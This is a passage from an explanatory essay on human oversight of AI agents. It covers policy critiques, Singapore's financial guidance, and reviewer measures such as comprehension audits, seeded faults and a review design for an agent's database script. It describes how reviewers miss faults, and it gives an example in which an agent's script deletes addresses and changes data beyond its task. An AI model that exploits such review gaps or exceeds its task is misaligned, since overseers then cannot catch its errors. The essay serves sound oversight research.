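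Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some emphasised the human's discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green made the broader criticism that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies therefore give governments cover to use faulty algorithms. He proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

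The survey shows what policies required, not how people behaved under them, so Green's pessimism rests on other research. The call screeners in Allegheny County are a partial counterexample, because they departed from the risk score more often when it was wrong. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are fallible but proposes designing institutions to allow for their failings. Langer and colleagues are also more optimistic than Green about oversight, provided overseers have power over the system, access to the facts and suitable intentions. Green's demand for evidence remains reasonable on either view, since an organisation can test whether its overseers meet those conditions.

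### Singapore's guidance for finance

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and that human oversight is one of several controls that institutions should match to their level of risk. Institutions have until 7 October 2028 to meet the expectations on human oversight, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026). MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 about further guidance on AI agents.

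A separate framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), already covers AI agents. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS developed it with financial institutions and technology firms for agents that can, for example, initiate payments or approve credit applications. Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* explains that it defines how institutions authorise an agent's actions, what triggers human oversight, and what they record at each decision. The framework is not binding, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisory expectations.

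A rule about when to call in a reviewer tells the institution what to do, and it can leave the reviewer free to decide on any grounds once she is involved. Chia Der Jiun, the head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, has said that an AI agent with more discretion and more impact needs stronger controls, according to The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. A bank could follow that principle by lengthening the checklist or by assigning a more expert reviewer, but these might have very different effects on how well it catches failures that the checklist doesn't cover.

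Cost will influence how much human review banks choose. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, a database company executive cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one bank's AI customer-service agent. One agent is a poor guide to others, but the figure helps explain why banks may want to review fewer actions. The executive recommends that banks collect evidence on where human checks catch serious problems and where they only cause delay.

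### Reasons before approval

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. They also propose that the software prompt reviewers at high-stakes moments with questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a field in which reviewers justify a decision in their own words. A reviewer who has to state her reasons may notice that she has none, so these measures address the confidence route.

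Some evidence supports this. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. In the experiment on AI-written plans, questions about hidden assumptions reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve accuracy.

These measures take up reviewers' time and irritate them. If every permission prompt had a text field, reviewers would soon fill it with phrases such as "looks fine", for the same reasons that cause approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues would reserve their questions for consequential actions and group related actions into one review, but someone would then have to decide in advance which actions are consequential.

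### Rotation and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Rotation could restore reviewers' attention and give them practice. But reviewers who move too often may not see enough ordinary work of one kind to notice when something is unusual. A team with only two database engineers also has too few people to rotate.

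To preserve skill, they recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. The shop's engineers might write one merge script a month by hand. Regulators in other fields require recent practice, as Gan and Gan describe. US reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before they return to duty. They also take an annual operating test. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in their aircraft type in the past 90 days.

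These rules show that requiring practice is workable, but not how much practice is enough. The kind of practice matters too, since pilots who trained on varied failures coped better with a related surprise. Writing scripts by hand would keep up an engineer's knowledge of databases but would teach her little about agents that leave notes for other agents. It would also lose some of the speed the shop gained from using an agent.

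Mitchell and colleagues would also change reviewers' incentives by removing targets that reward fast approval and barring people from reviewing work that benefits them. They argue that better software won't solve the problem, because explanations still depend on an attentive reader and no interface can cure the fatigue of a long session. Their article argues for these measures but doesn't test them.

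### A model of reserve skill

Gan and Gan ask how much skill an organisation must keep in reserve in case an automated checker fails. They measure the ability to detect a fault with the sensitivity index from signal detection theory,

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of faulty cases that reviewers flag, *F* is the share of sound cases they flag by mistake, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Subtracting *z*(*F*) means that reviewers can't score well by refusing everything. In the model, independent sources of evidence add up as

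*d*′² = *B* + *K* + *C*,

where *B* is what people could detect without special training, *K* is what their trained skill adds, and *C* is what the checker adds.

Suppose *B* is 0.25, *K* is 2.46 and the checker adds 6.25. If reviewers wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound cases, they catch 91 per cent of errors with the checker and 50 per cent when it contributes nothing. To catch 90 per cent without its contribution, they would need a *K* of 8.31, more than three times the 2.46 assumed here.

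Skill costs money to maintain. As long as the checker works, a better one leaves fewer errors for skilled people to catch, so an organisation that minimises its total costs will maintain less skill. Gan and Gan simulated three such organisations:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
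| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisations in this simulation foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every error, so the weak reserve is a deliberate choice to accept bad performance during rare failures in exchange for lower costs overall. A rule that reviewers must always be able to catch half of all errors without the checker would raise the third organisation's costs by about 15 per cent. It would not raise costs for the other two, because they already keep enough skill.

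Training cannot replace lost skill immediately. If reviewers lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, the organisation must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the skill it needs.

Gan and Gan's figures depend on parameters they chose, and they say existing evidence, including the Polish colonoscopy study, does not isolate the mechanism. Their result also holds only if a better checker makes human skill less useful. They acknowledge that some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, in which case the organisation might have reason to keep more skill.

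A checklist, like the checker, helps only with the failures it covers. If managers stop paying for practice because they have a good list, reviewers could become worse at finding unlisted failures. In the simulation, the organisation knows that the checker has failed and can respond. If the third organisation accepts false alarms on 20 per cent of sound cases instead of 5, it catches 50.6 per cent of errors at the start of the failure instead of 21.5. But a reviewer who meets an unlisted fault gets no warning that her list has failed. The model also covers only a specified type of error, so an organisation cannot use it to work out how much skill it needs for novel failures.

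### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits for laboratories that use AI to develop more advanced AI. The audits would test directly whether people understand work that AI did for them. An independent auditor selects a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, studies it, and then questions the people responsible for it at short notice. Those people may use AI to find and display material during the meeting, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

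The team must show that they thoroughly understand the design, the software's behaviour and the process they followed, and that they are reasonably familiar with the results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if researchers in the field don't know. At least one person must give an adequate answer on each important point. A failed audit stops the release of any system that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem, but individuals do not face discipline.

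Auditors can detect widespread ignorance by checking only a sample. If a share *p* of all the work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 99 per cent chance requires 17 audits if the failure rate is 25 per cent, and 90 if it is 5 per cent.

The proposal responds to signs that people are giving less attention to code. Bodkin and colleagues examined code changes in open-source AI projects between early 2024 and mid-2026. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of the early 2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for changes without such signs. The typical regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code, which may have overwhelmed reviewers, but the code may also have needed fewer comments per line. Comments are at best an indirect measure of understanding.

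No laboratory had piloted the audits when Bodkin and colleagues proposed them, and the team describes its grading rules as immature. The audits need expert auditors with deep access to a company, and these auditors may hesitate to fail a client that pays them. Staff may also cram for the meeting, so they get only short notice of it.

An audit would be useful for a reviewer with a checklist because ticked boxes cannot substitute for an explanation. It would address the practice route by revealing lost understanding and giving people a reason to maintain it. But a reviewer can understand a script's design and still miss a fault in it. The shop's engineer might explain the merge perfectly without knowing that the parcel scheduler reads delivery instructions, unless the auditor asked what other systems use the data.

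### Seeded faults

Planting errors in the material under review can test whether reviewers find them. Airports already use a version of this, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors should get a break, a different task or more training. Gan and Gan would also test reviewers on cases without errors, to count false alarms, and test them with their usual automated checker switched off.

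A useful test needs many cases. Gan and Gan estimate that 100 faulty and 100 clean cases are enough to distinguish a group that catches half of all errors from one that catches 90 per cent, but not to detect the skill lost in a single period of their model. Suppose the shop plants a fault in one script in 50 and a reviewer handles 40 scripts a day. She would see 100 planted faults in 125 working days. If only a quarter of the planted faults are missing from her checklist, she would need 500 days to see 100 of those. A team of 20 would need 25 days, but the result would describe the team rather than any one reviewer.

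Planting faults to measure reviewers' work also changes that work. If real faults of a certain kind occur once in 500 scripts, reviewers will meet ten planted faults for every real one of that kind, and may learn to recognise the planted ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for it.

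### Separate ratings, then an overall judgement

The management article *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), by Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, describes a way to combine a fixed procedure with discretion. Decision-makers agree beforehand on a few aspects to assess, use the facts to rate each one separately, and postpone any overall view until they have all the ratings. They then discuss the decision as a whole and may use intuition. The delay stops an early impression from influencing the ratings, and the final discussion lets decision-makers consider anything the ratings omit.

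Kahneman developed the idea as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He had interviewers rate recruits on six traits, one at a time, then close their eyes and give an overall rating. By his later account, the new interviews predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old ones, and the intuitive rating did as well as the sum of the six. This suggests that intuition can be useful after a structured assessment, though recruits' abilities are more familiar than an agent's unexpected behaviour.

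Before giving a verdict, a reviewer could rate how easily a script can be reversed, how closely its changes match the task, and how many other systems it affects. This would counter early confidence better than a row of ticks, because she may worry about a low rating even when nothing has failed. But it takes too long for routine prompts. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony had in mind decisions such as company acquisitions.

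### A design for the shop's database

The shop could combine several of these ideas to review its agent's merge script. IMDA, Singapore's communications and media regulator, gives updating a customer database as an example of an ability that makes agents both useful and risky.

**Listed checks.** Ordinary software, not the agent, would confirm that a recent backup exists, the tests pass, a reversing script is present, and the script contains no passwords. The reviewer would check the conditions on the delete and update commands herself, because a condition can be present and still select the wrong records, and she would find the command that deletes every address. She would see the software's results only after reading the script and writing a provisional verdict, so that they could not reassure her before she had looked.

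The form would then include an open question: "Which changes does this script make that the task did not require, and what uses that data?" Beside the question, the software would list every field that the script changed when it ran on a copy of the database. Delivery instructions would appear there, and the reviewer would have to explain them or find out who reads them. The question is deliberately more specific than "what else could be wrong?", because process questions of that kind seldom improved doctors' diagnoses. But it would not lead her to the locked table, since a lock changes no field. She would catch the lock only if she understood locks or noticed how long the trial run took.

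The reviewer could choose "stop" without selecting a reason, and explain later. This option would appear on every form, because nuclear operators mostly overlooked an optional power they had read about earlier in a procedure. Managers would not count stops against her. She would need a second engineer's agreement to approve a script that failed a listed check.

The shop should run each stopped script and a random sample of approved ones on a copy. If one of eight stopped scripts has a serious fault, and a serious fault does fifty times as much harm as a needless stop, the reviewer has prevented 50 units of harm and caused seven. A manager who looked only at the seven harmless scripts might wrongly conclude that the reviewer was too cautious.

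One script in 50 would contain a planted fault. A quarter of those faults would be missing from the checklist, and the people who write the checklist would not know them in advance. Reviewers would learn the answer soon after their verdict, and the shop would then retire each unlisted fault because it would no longer be a fair test. No planted script could reach the live database, even if a reviewer approved it. The shop could also borrow strange incidents from other companies that its own reviewers had not heard about, since these would be the closest it could get to novel faults.

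| Part | Route it addresses | Related evidence | What nobody appears to have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed checks after a first verdict | Attention and confidence | Lists helped medical students when they included the right answer, and doctors who saw a list after their diagnosis did not get worse | Whether this order protects the detection of unlisted faults in AI work |
| Open question with a summary of changes | Attention and confidence | Laboratory researchers caught agents' errors with checks based on what any correct result should show | This question and summary, for any agent |
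| Authority to stop | Authority | Some nuclear crews delayed a useful action because no step called for it | Whether a visible option leads to more correct refusals |
| Seeded faults with feedback | Practice and confidence | Bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but raised false alarms | Whether the skill carries over to novel failures |

Asking the open question about each of 40 scripts a day, at two minutes each, would add 80 minutes. The shop could ask it only about scripts that write to data other systems use, which might reduce the number to ten a day and the time to 20 minutes. But the shop would then need a complete list of those systems, and its list might omit the parcel scheduler.

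The parts might also interfere with one another. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, asking two kinds of question seemed to help less than asking one. Frequent planted faults could make reviewers overuse their power to stop. The shop could introduce the parts one at a time, starting each with a randomly chosen half of its reviewers a few months before the rest. During those months, it could compare how many unlisted planted faults and how many clean scripts each half refuses.
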